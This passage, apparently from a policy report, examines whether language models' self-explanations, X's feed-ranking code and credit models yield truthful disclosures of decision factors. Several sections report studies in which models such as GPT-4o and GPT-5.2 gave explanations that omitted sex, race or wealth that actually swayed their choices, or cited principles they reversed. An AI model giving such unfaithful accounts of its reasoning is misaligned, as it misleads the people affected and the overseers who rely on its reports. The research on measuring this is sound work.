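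Models varied in how much they disclosed. One race-related factor was mentioned in 67.5% of Grok 4.1 Fast's ordinary responses, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's. But in loan decisions, Grok's responses sometimes added that such details were "irrelevant to financial underwriting". The researchers counted that as a mention, so their filter could have let through a case where a response dismissed a factor that affected the decision. Training a model to reason at length didn't seem to improve disclosure. QwQ-32B, which had that training, had as many unstated factors in loan decisions as a related model without it.

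### Comparing claimed with actual influence

These tests check whether an explanation omitted a factor, but an explanation can also name a factor that had no effect on the decision. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) measured both errors by giving each factor two scores.

The first score is the factor's actual influence. Let p(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y to the original question, and p′(y) the probability after someone changes the factor and nothing else. The influence is

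Σ p′(y) × ln [p′(y) / p(y)]

summed over the possible answers, and averaged if there are several ways to change the factor. It is zero if the change makes no difference and grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart. The second score, the claimed influence, is the share of explanations that present the factor as a reason. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two scores across all the factors in the question.

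Matton and colleagues illustrated the problem with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They asked it 100 times which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse, a man of 54 or a woman of 26. It chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the sexes and left everything else alone, it chose the first candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. The actual influence of sex was therefore

0.70 × ln(0.70 / 0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30 / 0.74) = 0.69 − 0.27 = 0.42

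The explanations never mentioned sex. They cited personal traits and skills about 84% of the time and age about 67%, averaged over the two versions. To complete the example, suppose that swapping the traits would have reduced the second candidate's share from 74% to 64%, and swapping the ages would have reduced it to 70%:

| Factor | Actual influence | Claimed influence |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.42 | 0 |
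| Traits and skills | 0.02 (invented) | 0.84 |
| Age | 0.004 (invented) | 0.67 |

The correlation is −0.97, so an employer would do better to assume the opposite of the explanations. With only three factors, the exact figure means little. Matton and colleagues pooled information across questions to get steadier estimates.

A model's explanations can be nearly as bad in real cases. GPT-4o was asked which of two men helping with a bake sale, one rich and one low-income, was generally incompetent. Its explanations always cited what the men were doing, which had an influence of 0.03, and never their wealth, which had an influence of 0.64. The model usually chose neither man, and its explanations gave the question's ambiguity as the reason. But when the researchers removed the mentions of wealth, the model often picked one of the men, even though the question was just as ambiguous. Its training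 to avoid stereotypes had probably affected its original answers, and the explanations didn't mention that either.

Across 30 questions of this type, average faithfulness was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. All three scored lower on medical exam questions, at 0.30 to 0.50. These figures are very uncertain, and they describe models that companies have since replaced.

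Like single corrections to a credit application, this measure fails when either of two factors is enough for the decision. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) notes that neither factor is necessary in that case. An explanation that correctly cited both would therefore look unfaithful.

### What self-explanations get right

Hint tests also become less useful as models improve, because newer models follow the hints less often. In the documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic wrote that it lacked "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) quoted this statement in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* and tried a different approach, on the premise that if an explanation reveals how a model decides, reading it should help people predict the model's other decisions.

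They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, short profiles of people and asked for a prediction, such as whether an employee would soon leave. Five other language models then had to guess what the first model would answer for a similar person who differed in one or two respects. They guessed once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

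(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the guessers are right 75% of the time without the explanation and 81% with it, the score is 0.06 / 0.25, or 24%.

Every model's explanations helped, with scores from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanation helped more than one from another company's model that had given the same answer, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack. But the advantage was only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the score was 35.9% with the model's own explanations and 31.7% with another's. Most of the benefit therefore came from having any sensible explanation of the answer, which a lender could get without using the model that made the decision.

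Mayne and colleagues also counted explanations that led all five guessers to the wrong prediction. The rate was about 15% for the weakest model and 6–9% for the leading ones. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and making it swerve and kill four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were reversed, it made the car swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

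That example is not typical. When models predicted income, misleading explanations were more common than usual if education or occupation changed, but not if sex or race did. The researchers concluded that models mostly have trouble explaining how they use the most relevant facts. That is hardly better for a lender, because those are the facts a refusal notice has to get right.

### Training models to report on themselves

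Ordinary training doesn't reward a model for describing its own decisions correctly, so several groups have checked models' self-explanations against a known answer or trained models to give better explanations.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini randomly chosen preferences. They invented 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for instance, always chose between two flats that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each attribute had a random multiplier between −100 and 100. Multiplying each attribute's value by its multiplier and adding the results gave a flat's score, and Macbeth preferred the flat with the higher score. They trained the models on 50 choices per character but never showed them the multipliers.

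The researchers first worked out from new choices which multipliers each model had actually learned. They then asked it, in separate conversations, how heavily it counted each attribute. Common sense couldn't supply the answer, since Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. In a second stage, they trained the models on correct reports for some characters and tested them on others. The table shows the correlation between reported and actual multipliers:

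| Preferences | Model | Before training on reports | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ones added by the researchers | GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| | GPT-4o mini | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| The model's own, for new characters | GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| | GPT-4o mini | 0.40 | 0.70 |

Versions of the models without the random preferences couldn't predict them (correlations of 0.10 and −0.01). The improvement on the models' own preferences matters most for disclosure, because nobody knows in advance which multipliers a lender's model has learned.

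A correlation of 0.54 leaves about 70% of the variation in the multipliers unexplained, and 0.75 leaves about 44%. The characters' choices also followed a formula with five terms and no interactions, much like a scorecard, which made the task easier by giving it a short correct answer. A model in which card use matters only after a missed payment has no single multiplier for card use. Plunkett and colleagues also left open whether the models' reports came from introspection, since learning the preferences might have taught the models to describe themselves accurately as a side effect.

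Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, applied the same idea to hints. They kept one copy of a small model, Qwen3-8B, unchanged and trained another copy to predict whether removing a hint would change the first copy's answer and, if so, what the new answer would be. The trained copy was entirely right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for a different model with the same training and 8.9% for Qwen3-8B without training. The untrained model predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had arranged for about half of the answers to change.

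A lender could copy this design by keeping its decision model fixed and training a second copy to explain it. But the copy learns from the results of real reruns to predict the outcome of a test that the lender could run directly on the application. Li and colleagues wrote that people must always check such explanations with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

Unlike those two studies, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) looked inside the models while they described themselves. Working with Anthropic's Claude models, Lindsey recorded the pattern of internal activity that goes with a word such as "dust", added that pattern while the model was processing an unrelated prompt, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injected thought before writing the word and then identified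 the word. Otherwise, the model could have worked out the answer by reading what it had just written.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding about 20% of the time with the most favourable injection strength and location. In 100 runs with nothing injected, none of the publicly available models reported an injected thought, so the successes weren't lucky guesses. In one failed run with "ocean" injected, the model reported no injected thought and then wrote that the ocean remained calm.

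Another of Lindsey's experiments bears more directly on whether a model can state its reasons. Lindsey put the out-of-place word "bread" into Claude's answer and then asked about it, and Claude called it an accident. When Lindsey also added the pattern for "bread" to Claude's earlier internal activity, Claude accepted the word as intended. Claude's account of its intentions therefore depended partly on its internal state, as a faithful account must. The experiment also shows that tampering with that state can produce a false account.

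Lindsey called the ability "highly unreliable" and dependent on context. None of these experiments tested whether a model can say which of thirty facts led to a refusal, which is a much harder task than noticing a foreign pattern.

### People misreport their reasons too

Defenders of self-explanations can reply that people are no better at explaining their own decisions. Nisbett and Wilson made the classic case in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, which resembles a hint test with human subjects, shoppers had to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They tended to pick the pair on the far right, but none of them gave its position as a reason.

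Later results are mixed. Plunkett and colleagues cite studies in which people reported quite accurately how much weight they gave different attributes. The highest correlation they know of between reported and actual weights is about 0.80, not much higher than the correlation for their trained models. If the law accepts a loan officer's account of a refusal, it seems inconsistent to reject a model's account that is about as accurate.

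American credit law sets a lower standard for explaining human decisions than for explaining those of scoring systems. Under the official interpretations of Regulation B, a lender that relies on human judgement must give reasons that relate to factors the decision-maker actually reviewed. The lender doesn't have to prove that those factors caused the refusal, which would be impossible for most human decisions. A language model that decides from a prompt could fall under the same provision, because the regulation treats any system as judgemental unless it is a statistically sound scoring system. But the provision refers to a person making the decision and plainly wasn't written with software in mind.

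The usual answer to this objection is that a human's stated reason can bind the person who gives it, as well as report a cause. If a loan officer refuses an applicant for high credit card use, his manager can ask why he approved a similar applicant last week. If the applicant pays down her balance and returns, he has to approve her or explain himself again. Lawyers can also question him under oath, compare his answers with his files and emails, and show that his stated reason was a pretext.

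The reason a language model gives for one decision has no effect on its next decision unless someone puts that reason into the next prompt. GPT-5.2's principle of not taking active measures is an example. Asking the model a follow-up question doesn't help much, because the answer is another self-explanation, which is open to the same doubts as the first and may differ from one run to the next.

A company can make up for part of this by adopting the model's statement as its own. It can promise to approve anyone who corrects the listed problems, and it is answerable if the notice turns out to be false, so the applicant has someone to hold to the stated reason. But adopting a statement doesn't make it true. A loan officer has at least patchy knowledge of his own thinking, while a company that copies out a model's reasons knows only what the text says. Errors in a widely used model also affect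 more decisions than one officer's unconscious habits do. Arcuschin and colleagues estimated that a shift of 3–5% in such a model would affect tens of thousands of decisions.

A model is, however, easier to test than a person, because a company can have it judge the same résumé under another name as often as it likes, with no memory of the earlier decision. The company could treat the model's explanation as a draft and, before sending the refusal notice, check that correcting all the listed problems together would reverse the decision. Changing the applicant's sex, religion or tone of writing would show whether any of those played a part.

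A company can rerun a decision to check the model's stated factors only if it keeps the exact model, prompt and settings behind that decision. Many companies rent a language model from an outside provider, and if the provider updates or withdraws it, nobody can rerun the refusal. The company then can't verify the statement it gave the applicant, and it has no employee who remembers making the decision.

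## What can a social media feed disclose about its main parameters?

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to describe their feeds in general terms, but outsiders can rarely compare the description with the feed itself. X, formerly Twitter, is a partial exception because it has published much of the code for its For You feed, which mixes posts from accounts a person follows with posts from accounts they don't.

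### How X's feed ranks posts

X published the code on 20 January 2026 and made large updates on 15 May and 13 August. In the documentation for the May version, X (2026) sets out what happens when someone opens the feed:

1. One component fetches recent posts from accounts the person follows.
2. Another searches for posts by strangers. A network turns the person's history into a list of numbers, a second network does the same for each post, and the search picks the posts whose numbers match the person's best.
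3. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the person has already seen, and posts that come from blocked accounts or contain muted words.
4. A transformer, the type of deep network behind language models, takes in the person's past likes, replies and other actions. For each remaining post, it predicts the probability that the person will like it, reply to it, share it, report it and so on.
5. The system multiplies each probability by an *action weight* and adds up the results.
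6. Further rules adjust the scores, and the highest-scoring posts go into the feed after a last check for spam, violence and similar content.

If p₁, p₂ and so on are the predicted probabilities and a₁, a₂ and so on are the action weights, the fifth step is

score = a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + …

The action weights are constants that engineers can edit in a configuration file. They are separate from the transformer's own weights, which come from training. The transformer's prediction for a post does not depend on which other posts are candidates.

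The 2023 version used hundreds of features that engineers had designed by hand, according to helloai's *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*, a newsletter account of the May code. These features included estimates of which people a user would interact with and which communities a post was popular in. X wrote that it has now eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" (rules of thumb), and that the transformer determines relevance from each user's history.

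The claim is narrower than it seems, because engineers still choose which actions to predict, how much each one counts, which posts to remove and some of the inputs. helloai found that the model receives a post's age in 60-minute steps, although no written rule now sets how much age should matter. The newsletter also reported that the old system for grouping users into communities was gone, but Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian news report on the August update, lists it as one of the sources of strangers' posts. Either X brought it back or the May code was incomplete.

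Replacing hand-made features with a transformer also made the system harder to check by reading its code. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the media researcher Gregor Wiedemann argued that the new code is less transparent than it appears, because any preference for certain content is now in the trained model. A model that has learned that outrage attracts replies can favour outrage even if no line of code mentions it.

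### What X published and what it kept back

The first release left out the numbers that matter most. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, found no action weights, trained model, training data or advertising code in it, although Elon Musk had promised all the code used to recommend both ordinary posts and advertisements. Later releases filled some of these gaps:

| Release | Main additions | Still missing |
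|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Steps of the ranking process, design of the model | Action weights, trained model, training data, advertising code |
| May 2026 | A small trained model, code for placing advertisements | Action weights, the full trained model |
| August 2026 | Action weights, training code, rules on visibility | The full trained model, the advertising auction, some cutoffs and instructions |

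*What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the August code, explains that X published the design of its ranking model but not its learned weights. X also withheld the instructions for a separate AI system that classifies posts, for example as spam. An outsider can therefore read a rule that hides spam from strangers but can't find out what counts as spam.

### Ranking two posts

Suppose the user in Lyon opens X, and the system has two posts left to rank. One is a photograph from a cycling club he follows, and the other is a stranger's provocative post about cycle lanes. The action weights below are the ones X published in August, as Antipov reported them. The probabilities are invented, and the example ignores all other actions.

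| Predicted action | Action weight | Photograph: probability | Photograph: contribution | Cycle lanes: probability | Cycle lanes: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 0.100 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 6% | 0.300 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.2% | 0.040 | 0.1% | 0.020 |
| Report | −234 | 0.001% | −0.002 | 0.02% | −0.047 |
| Total | | | 0.188 | | 0.293 |

The stranger's post ranks higher because the user is more likely to reply to it, even though he is five times as likely to like the photograph. If we invent weights of 2 for both a like and a reply, the photograph ranks higher, with a score of 0.458 against 0.173. Changing the published action weights therefore changes what he sees.

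The adjustments X makes after the sum can also change which post comes first. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the August code, found that X multiplies the scores of strangers' posts by 0.75. That lowers the cycle-lane post to 0.220, which still ranks first. But X also multiplies the score of an author's second post by 0.625, the third by about 0.44, and so on down to a minimum of 0.25. If the stranger already had a higher-scoring post among the candidates, the cycle-lane post would fall to 0.137 and the photograph would come first.

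Up to this point, the system works like a scorecard, but its rows contain a deep network's predictions instead of facts such as a missed payment.

### Which factors X can name

The cycle-lane post came first because the user was likely to reply to it, but this does not explain why the model put the chance of a reply at 6%. The reason cannot be found in any single line of code, because the transformer computes that figure by applying its learned weights to his whole recorded history and the post together.

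| Level | What X could name |
|---|---|
| Aim | Showing posts that the user is likely to act on |
| Importance of each action | A likely reply counts for more than an equally likely like |
| Data | Past likes, replies and shares, and the accounts the user follows |
| Filters and adjustments | Blocked accounts, muted words, repeated authors, a discount for strangers |
| Why the model expects this user to reply to this post | Perhaps nothing short |

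The last row includes "perhaps" because nobody outside X can examine the full model. Amazon's researchers found that a few dozen named types of behaviour could describe most of what a recommender represented about each shopper or film viewer. X's model might contain something similar, such as "argues about transport". X would still have to show that this feature raised the probability of a reply, and a different feature might matter for the next post.

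X could test a simpler explanation by removing part of the user's history and running the model again, which no one else can do with the actual model. Suppose that without his earlier replies about cycle lanes, the probability of a reply falls from 6% to 1%. The post's total then drops from 0.293 to 0.043, and X could truthfully tell him that the post came first because he had replied to similar ones. But if he also argues about parking and road taxes, removing any one of these subjects might change nothing, just as fixing one problem would not have helped the loan applicant whose two problems were each enough for a refusal.

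### The size of a number and the importance of a factor

Publishing the action weights led people to misunderstand their relative importance, which platforms have a duty to explain. Dividing the size of the report weight (234) by the like weight (0.5) gives 468, so people began to claim that one report cancels out 468 likes. According to Antipov, X's developers added a correction to the code the day after the release. The system multiplies each weight by the probability that the viewer will like or report the post, not the number of likes or reports the post has already received. On average, a report is more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a large weight to have any effect.

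In the example with two posts, the action weight for a report is almost 47 times as large as the weight for a reply, but the reply contributes over six times as much to the cycle-lane post's score. A factor's importance depends on both its weight and how much its predictions vary from post to post. X published only the weights. To rank its main parameters by their influence on what people see, X would have to measure each factor's contributions over a large sample of real feeds.

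The code also contains a prediction that has no direct influence on the score. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reported that the model predicts whether someone will pause on a post, but that the action weight for this is zero. The predicted length of the pause has a weight of 0.004 per second. A product manager working from a list of the model's outputs could easily mistakenly name the prediction of whether someone will pause as a parameter.

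### Changes since 2023

The named factors in Twitter's ranking code have lasted better than their weights. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from New York University's CSMaP, reported that the code's documentation in 2023 valued a like at half a repost and a reply at 27 reposts. A reply therefore counted 54 times as much as an equally likely like. In August 2026, a reply normally counted ten times as much as an equally likely like. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* noted that platforms often change such weights, and that Twitter had already updated its file once since publishing it.

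X recently raised the action weight for replies to friends. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found that, under certain conditions, X adds 15 to the usual weight of 5 when the user and the author of an original post follow each other. If the cycling club followed the user in Lyon back and its photograph met those conditions, the photograph's score would rise from 0.188 to 0.338, above the stranger's post. A general statement that X considers how likely people are to reply would have stayed true after this change, but a statement that replies count ten times as much as likes would have become wrong for friends' posts.

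Even well-informed people can describe such a change inaccurately. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, called it a "15x boost", but going from 5 to 20 multiplies the value by four. Bier may have been describing an earlier setting, or someone may have mistaken adding 15 for multiplying by 15. A company that drafts its legal disclosures from its staff's recollections could make the same mistake.

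X trains the transformer continuously, so its predictions about which posts people will reply to could change even if every published action weight stays the same.

### What platforms say under Article 27

The act requires very large platforms to pay for an independent audit each year. Chapman (2025), in *From Ambiguity to Accountability*, compared what the first round of audits found about recommender systems, including how each platform had interpreted "main parameters":

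| Platform | Definition of "main parameters" |
|---|---|
| TikTok | "broad categories of signals" |
| Snap | "primary factors determining output" |
| Pinterest | Those "most significant in determining" recommendations |
| YouTube and X | No definition of their own |

In its audit of Facebook, Ernst & Young noted that the company had to supplement many of the act's obligations with its own definitions of ambiguous terms. The platforms thus helped set the standard that their auditors applied.

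TikTok's definition of main parameters is the easiest to satisfy. A heading such as "your interactions" is a broad category of signals that would apply to almost any personalised feed, including every version of X's. A user couldn't learn from it whether lingering on a video counts for more than liking it. Even the European Commission's guidelines for marketplaces, which allow such grouping, call for an explanation of how the categories affect the ranking. Snap's definition is stricter because it covers factors that determine the output, so a listed factor must actually affect it.

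X's published code gives far more detail than Article 27 demands, but it doesn't meet the article's requirement for a plain-language explanation in the terms and conditions. X could, however, use the code to write a better statement than "your interactions". For example, it could say that it ranks posts mainly by how likely each user is to like, reply to, share or report them, that it predicts this from the user's past activity, and that a reply normally counts ten times as much as a like when both are equally likely. It could also include the reason given in the code, which according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5* is that rarer actions need larger multipliers to affect the score at all. This statement would be short and easy to understand, and the configuration file supports it.

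X has also begun to tell authors about some decisions on their own posts. *X is testing a tool that will let users see* (Bell, 2026) reported in August that the company was testing a way for people to check whether it had restricted their posts. The tool summarizes the labels that may have limited an account's visibility over the past month. By 21 September, it also covered reductions in visibility due to local laws, according to *X now tells users when local laws have reduced their posts' visibility* (Washenko, 2026). These disclosures cover filters, where each factor is a written rule or a named label. They don't explain to a reader why one unrestricted post appeared above another.

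### Comparing statements with real feeds

Researchers without access to a platform's model can still study what it shows people. In an early study of TikTok, Vombatkere and colleagues (2024) used viewing histories donated by users to examine how strongly liking, following and watching time were associated with later recommendations. Such data can reveal a mismatch if, for example, a platform names likes as a leading factor but people's likes have no visible relation to what they are shown next. The data are less useful for telling which factor caused a recommendation, since people tend to like the videos they also watch to the end.

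404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) describes a larger study of X, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The researchers recruited 715 American users in September and October 2024. A browser extension collected their For You and Following feeds, the latter containing only posts from accounts they followed. The participants also answered a questionnaire about their values, such as tolerance or dominance.

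Posts from followed accounts tended to reflect people's stated values, but the posts the algorithm was more likely to amplify tended to conflict with those values. Replies seem to be part of the reason. They made up only 6.8% of interactions, but people often replied to posts they disagreed with, and the algorithm appeared to learn a lot from those replies. The pattern was stronger among Democrats, for reasons the researchers couldn't establish.

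X could say that its feed shows people posts "relevant" to them, but that would be hard to reconcile with these results, at least as most readers understand the word. Saying that it shows people posts they are likely to reply to would fit the results well and, unlike the first description, would warn users that arguing with a post may bring more like it.

The study was observational, and the researchers collected the data more than a year before X published its current code, so the study can't confirm that the August action weights produce the same effect. Bier's response is more direct evidence about the current system. He wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to "ragebait", and that the extra weight for friends' posts had reduced it by an order of magnitude. If he is right, changing one named factor had a large effect on what people saw. X has not published the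 measurements behind this claim.

### What the auditors tested

Auditors can ask for more than outside researchers can, but in the first round of audits they used this access unevenly. Chapman found that YouTube's auditor compared recommendations before and after changing a user's settings and concluded that the settings influenced the main parameter. Pinterest's auditor examined code and documents to check that opting out of profiling affected the parameters. Facebook's auditor appears to have mostly reviewed documents. X's auditor planned substantive testing but didn't carry it out for lack of resources.

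Even YouTube's test shows only that a control works, not that the criteria in the terms and conditions matter more than the ones left out. Showing that would require changing listed and unlisted factors and comparing the effects. Chapman found little discussion of actual platform data in the audits and asked what benchmarks the auditors had used to decide that a list was sufficient. A favourable opinion on Article 27 from that round is therefore evidence that a platform published a text that met its own or its auditor's definition, but weak evidence that the text was accurate in the strong sense.

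It is too early to say whether the 2026 audits did better. Scott and Jahangir (2026) surveyed this year's documents on 1 December, in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, before companies had published all of them. They traced four topics across 12 services (the EU's guidelines on protecting minors, age checks, generative AI and scams), but not ranking disclosures.

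### Enforcement

In 2025 the European Commission accepted binding commitments from AliExpress, an online marketplace, on subjects that included the transparency of its recommender systems. But the Commission does not appear to have ruled that any social media platform published a false list of its main parameters.

The European Commission's best-known case about a feed rests on other articles. On 6 November 2026, the Commission objected to "rabbit holes", long runs of similar videos about subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) explains that this preliminary finding concerns Article 34, which requires very large platforms to assess the risks their systems create, and Article 35, which requires them to take reasonable and effective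 measures against those risks. An earlier preliminary finding also criticised TikTok's assessment of the harm that features such as autoplay and its personalised recommender could cause (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026).

Officials described the November case as the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major social media platform's engagement-based recommender, according to *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026). The finding isn't final, and TikTok can examine the evidence and respond. If the Commission confirms the breach, TikTok faces a fine of up to 6% of its global annual revenue.

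The Commission complained that the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it TikTok's feed recommends. It didn't need to know why the model chose any particular video. TikTok could state this pattern in its terms and conditions as an accurate description of a main parameter, and the case under Articles 34 and 35 would be just as strong.

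## Which disclosures would be true of a deep network?

Companies can make several kinds of true statements about a deep network without knowing why it produced a particular output. Most of these statements require fewer of the five conditions than a list of principal reasons does, but each omits something another reader would want.

### Replace the network with a model that has real factors

The most direct solution is to avoid using a deep network. Cynthia Rudin is the best-known advocate of this view. In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), she and her colleagues argued that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models wherever possible, instead of opaque models with explanations added afterwards.

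For credit, the usual candidate is an additive model. *DNAMite* (2024) gives the general form:

f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

β₀ is a constant, and each of the other terms is a curve that turns one input feature into points. In a scorecard, each curve is a set of steps. A lender can print the whole model as one plot per feature. Newer versions, such as the *explainable boosting machine*, learn the curves from data and can add terms for pairs of features, so a nearly full card together with a missed payment could be one factor with its own points.

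In 2018 FICO, the company behind the main American credit score, challenged researchers to predict which homeowners would repay a line of credit and to explain the predictions. *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (2020) describes the data as 10,459 applications with 23 features from credit records. For some features, risk could only rise or only fall as the feature's value increased.

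*An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018) entered an additive model that respected those directions. According to a later account, *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021), the model ranked a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter about 80% of the time, and making it interpretable did not reduce its accuracy. Another team used only two rules with three conditions each. *AI Explainability 360* (2021) reports that these rules were right for 72% of applicants, compared with about 74% for the best model of any kind, a difference of about 200 mistakes per 10,000 applications.

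These models nearly meet all five conditions. However, one of the 23 features is an external risk estimate, which is itself a score. A refusal that names this score is accurate about the model, but the applicant learns little from it. In Pratama and Tseng's study, a lender's own loan grade similarly concealed a past default.

Results on other tables of data are less favourable. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the standings, as of late October, of 99 methods on the 51 datasets of TabArena, a public benchmark. Elo ratings, as in chess, reflect how often one method beats another.

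| Method | Elo rating | How much lower the best method's error was, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 988 | 34% |
| Explainable boosting machine | 1,254 | 21% |
| LightGBM (many decision trees) | 1,411 | 17% |
| TabAbax (a pretrained deep network) | 1,676 | 11% |

*Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026) explains that a model with a 400-point lead is expected to win about 91% of the time. By the same formula, the explainable boosting machine should lose to LightGBM on about 71% of datasets and to TabAbax on about 92%.

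The best model's lead can be tiny, though. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) found that on heart disease screening data, an explainable boosting machine scored 0.8430 and CatBoost, a leading tree model, scored 0.8439. The explainable model processed 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while one pretrained network took 19 minutes.

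*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that additive models perform worse on datasets dominated by interactions among many features, which they can't represent. A lender can't easily tell in advance whether its own data are like that. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for yes-or-no predictions, the kind a loan decision needs. The lender would have to train both types of model and compare them.

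Rudin and colleagues argued in 2021 that interpretable models could solve even the most difficult image benchmarks. Interpretable language models still seem to need much more computation, since OpenAI's weight-sparse models needed far more than ordinary ones. An additive model for a feed would also need a network to turn text and video into features first, because posts don't come with features that describe their content.

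*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (2026) proposes a compromise for tabular data. A pretrained network selects past cases similar to the applicant's, and a simple additive rule based on those cases makes the prediction. The factors in this rule actually determine the prediction, so a refusal notice could list them. But the rule differs for each applicant, so no single standing description would cover them all, and the network still determines which past cases count as similar.

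Retraining even an ordinary additive model could change its published curves. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) notes that additive models with similar accuracy can show quite different patterns.

Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) raised a more basic objection in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, that an explainable model doesn't guarantee explainable decisions. The lender with 400 yes-or-no questions is an extreme example. They also noted that a company may be unable to switch to a simpler model if its system combines several models.

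### Say what would have changed the outcome

In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed using counterfactuals to explain automated decisions without describing the model's internal workings. Suppose a lender scores applicants by taking their income in thousands and subtracting half the percentage of their credit card limit that they use. It approves anyone who scores at least 10. An applicant earns 30,000 and uses 80% of her limit.

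| | Income | Card use | Income − ½ card use | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her application | 30 | 80% | −10 | Refused |
| Pays down her card | 30 | 40% | 10 | Approved |
| Earns more | 50 | 80% | 10 | Approved |
| Does some of both | 40 | 60% | 10 | Approved |

The lender could truthfully tell her that she would have got the loan with card use of 40%, with an income of 50,000, or with the combination in the last row. If a deep network replaced the formula, the lender could check each statement just as easily by running the network again. These statements require factors that affect the decision and have names, but the factors don't have to be few or separable. If she is going to act on the advice, the model also has to stay the same.

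Fernández-Loría and colleagues defined an explanation as a set of inputs that would change the decision if all of them changed, but not if only some did. They prefer such sets to importance scores, partly because an input with a large score may not affect the decision. Scores also don't show whether an applicant needs to change one input or several.

Many explanations can be true of the same decision, and the difficulty is choosing among them. *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions* (2020) used a model with only two rules for approving applicants in the FICO data and found seven different minimal explanations for refusals. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's *Explanation Hacking* (2024) says a complex model can have thousands of explanations for a single decision. Some describe impossible people, such as a patient who weighs more but has a lower body mass index.

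Wachter and colleagues hoped that counterfactual explanations would help people understand a decision, contest it and get a different result next time. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh argued that these aims conflict. In their example, a bank refuses a 65-year-old a loan mainly because he is close to retirement. The bank could tell him that he would have got the loan if he were five to ten years younger, which gives him the main reason but nothing he can change. Or it could tell him that he would have got it with $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more income. He could act on that advice, but he wouldn't learn that his age counted against him, which might be grounds for a complaint.

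Many researchers prefer *recourse*, meaning explanations that list only changes a person can make. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh objected that such explanations shift responsibility from the company to the applicant. They imagined a landlord whose building burned quickly because its materials broke fire regulations. The landlord could truthfully tell the tenants that the fire wouldn't have spread if they had owned no books or furniture and had installed several fountain walls.

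A recourse filter could remove several factors from explanations of decisions in the FICO data. *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data* (2019) assumed that applicants can't change the age of their oldest account, the average age of their accounts or their external risk estimate. If any of these was a principal reason for a refusal, an American lender that left it out of the explanation would break Regulation B. A lender could avoid this by giving at least two counterfactual explanations, one for the smallest change of any kind and one for the smallest change the applicant could make.

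The unfiltered version is also better for finding errors. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019) includes an explanation from the FICO data showing that the only thing wrong with an application was a missing external risk estimate, recorded as −9. Saving more money would not have helped that applicant, who needed someone to find the missing record.

### Describe the aim, the data and the design

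Companies know what they trained a network to predict, which categories of data it receives and what happens to its output, because people decided these things. Disclosures of these choices can be true even if the network doesn't have a few separable factors, and they stay true through retraining unless someone changes the design.

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that companies can disclose much of this with little benefit to competitors. They imagine that Amazon has an infallible model for finding the best engineers. Amazon might reasonably hide the model's inner workings from Google and Meta, but naming the data, sources and labels behind it would hardly help them.

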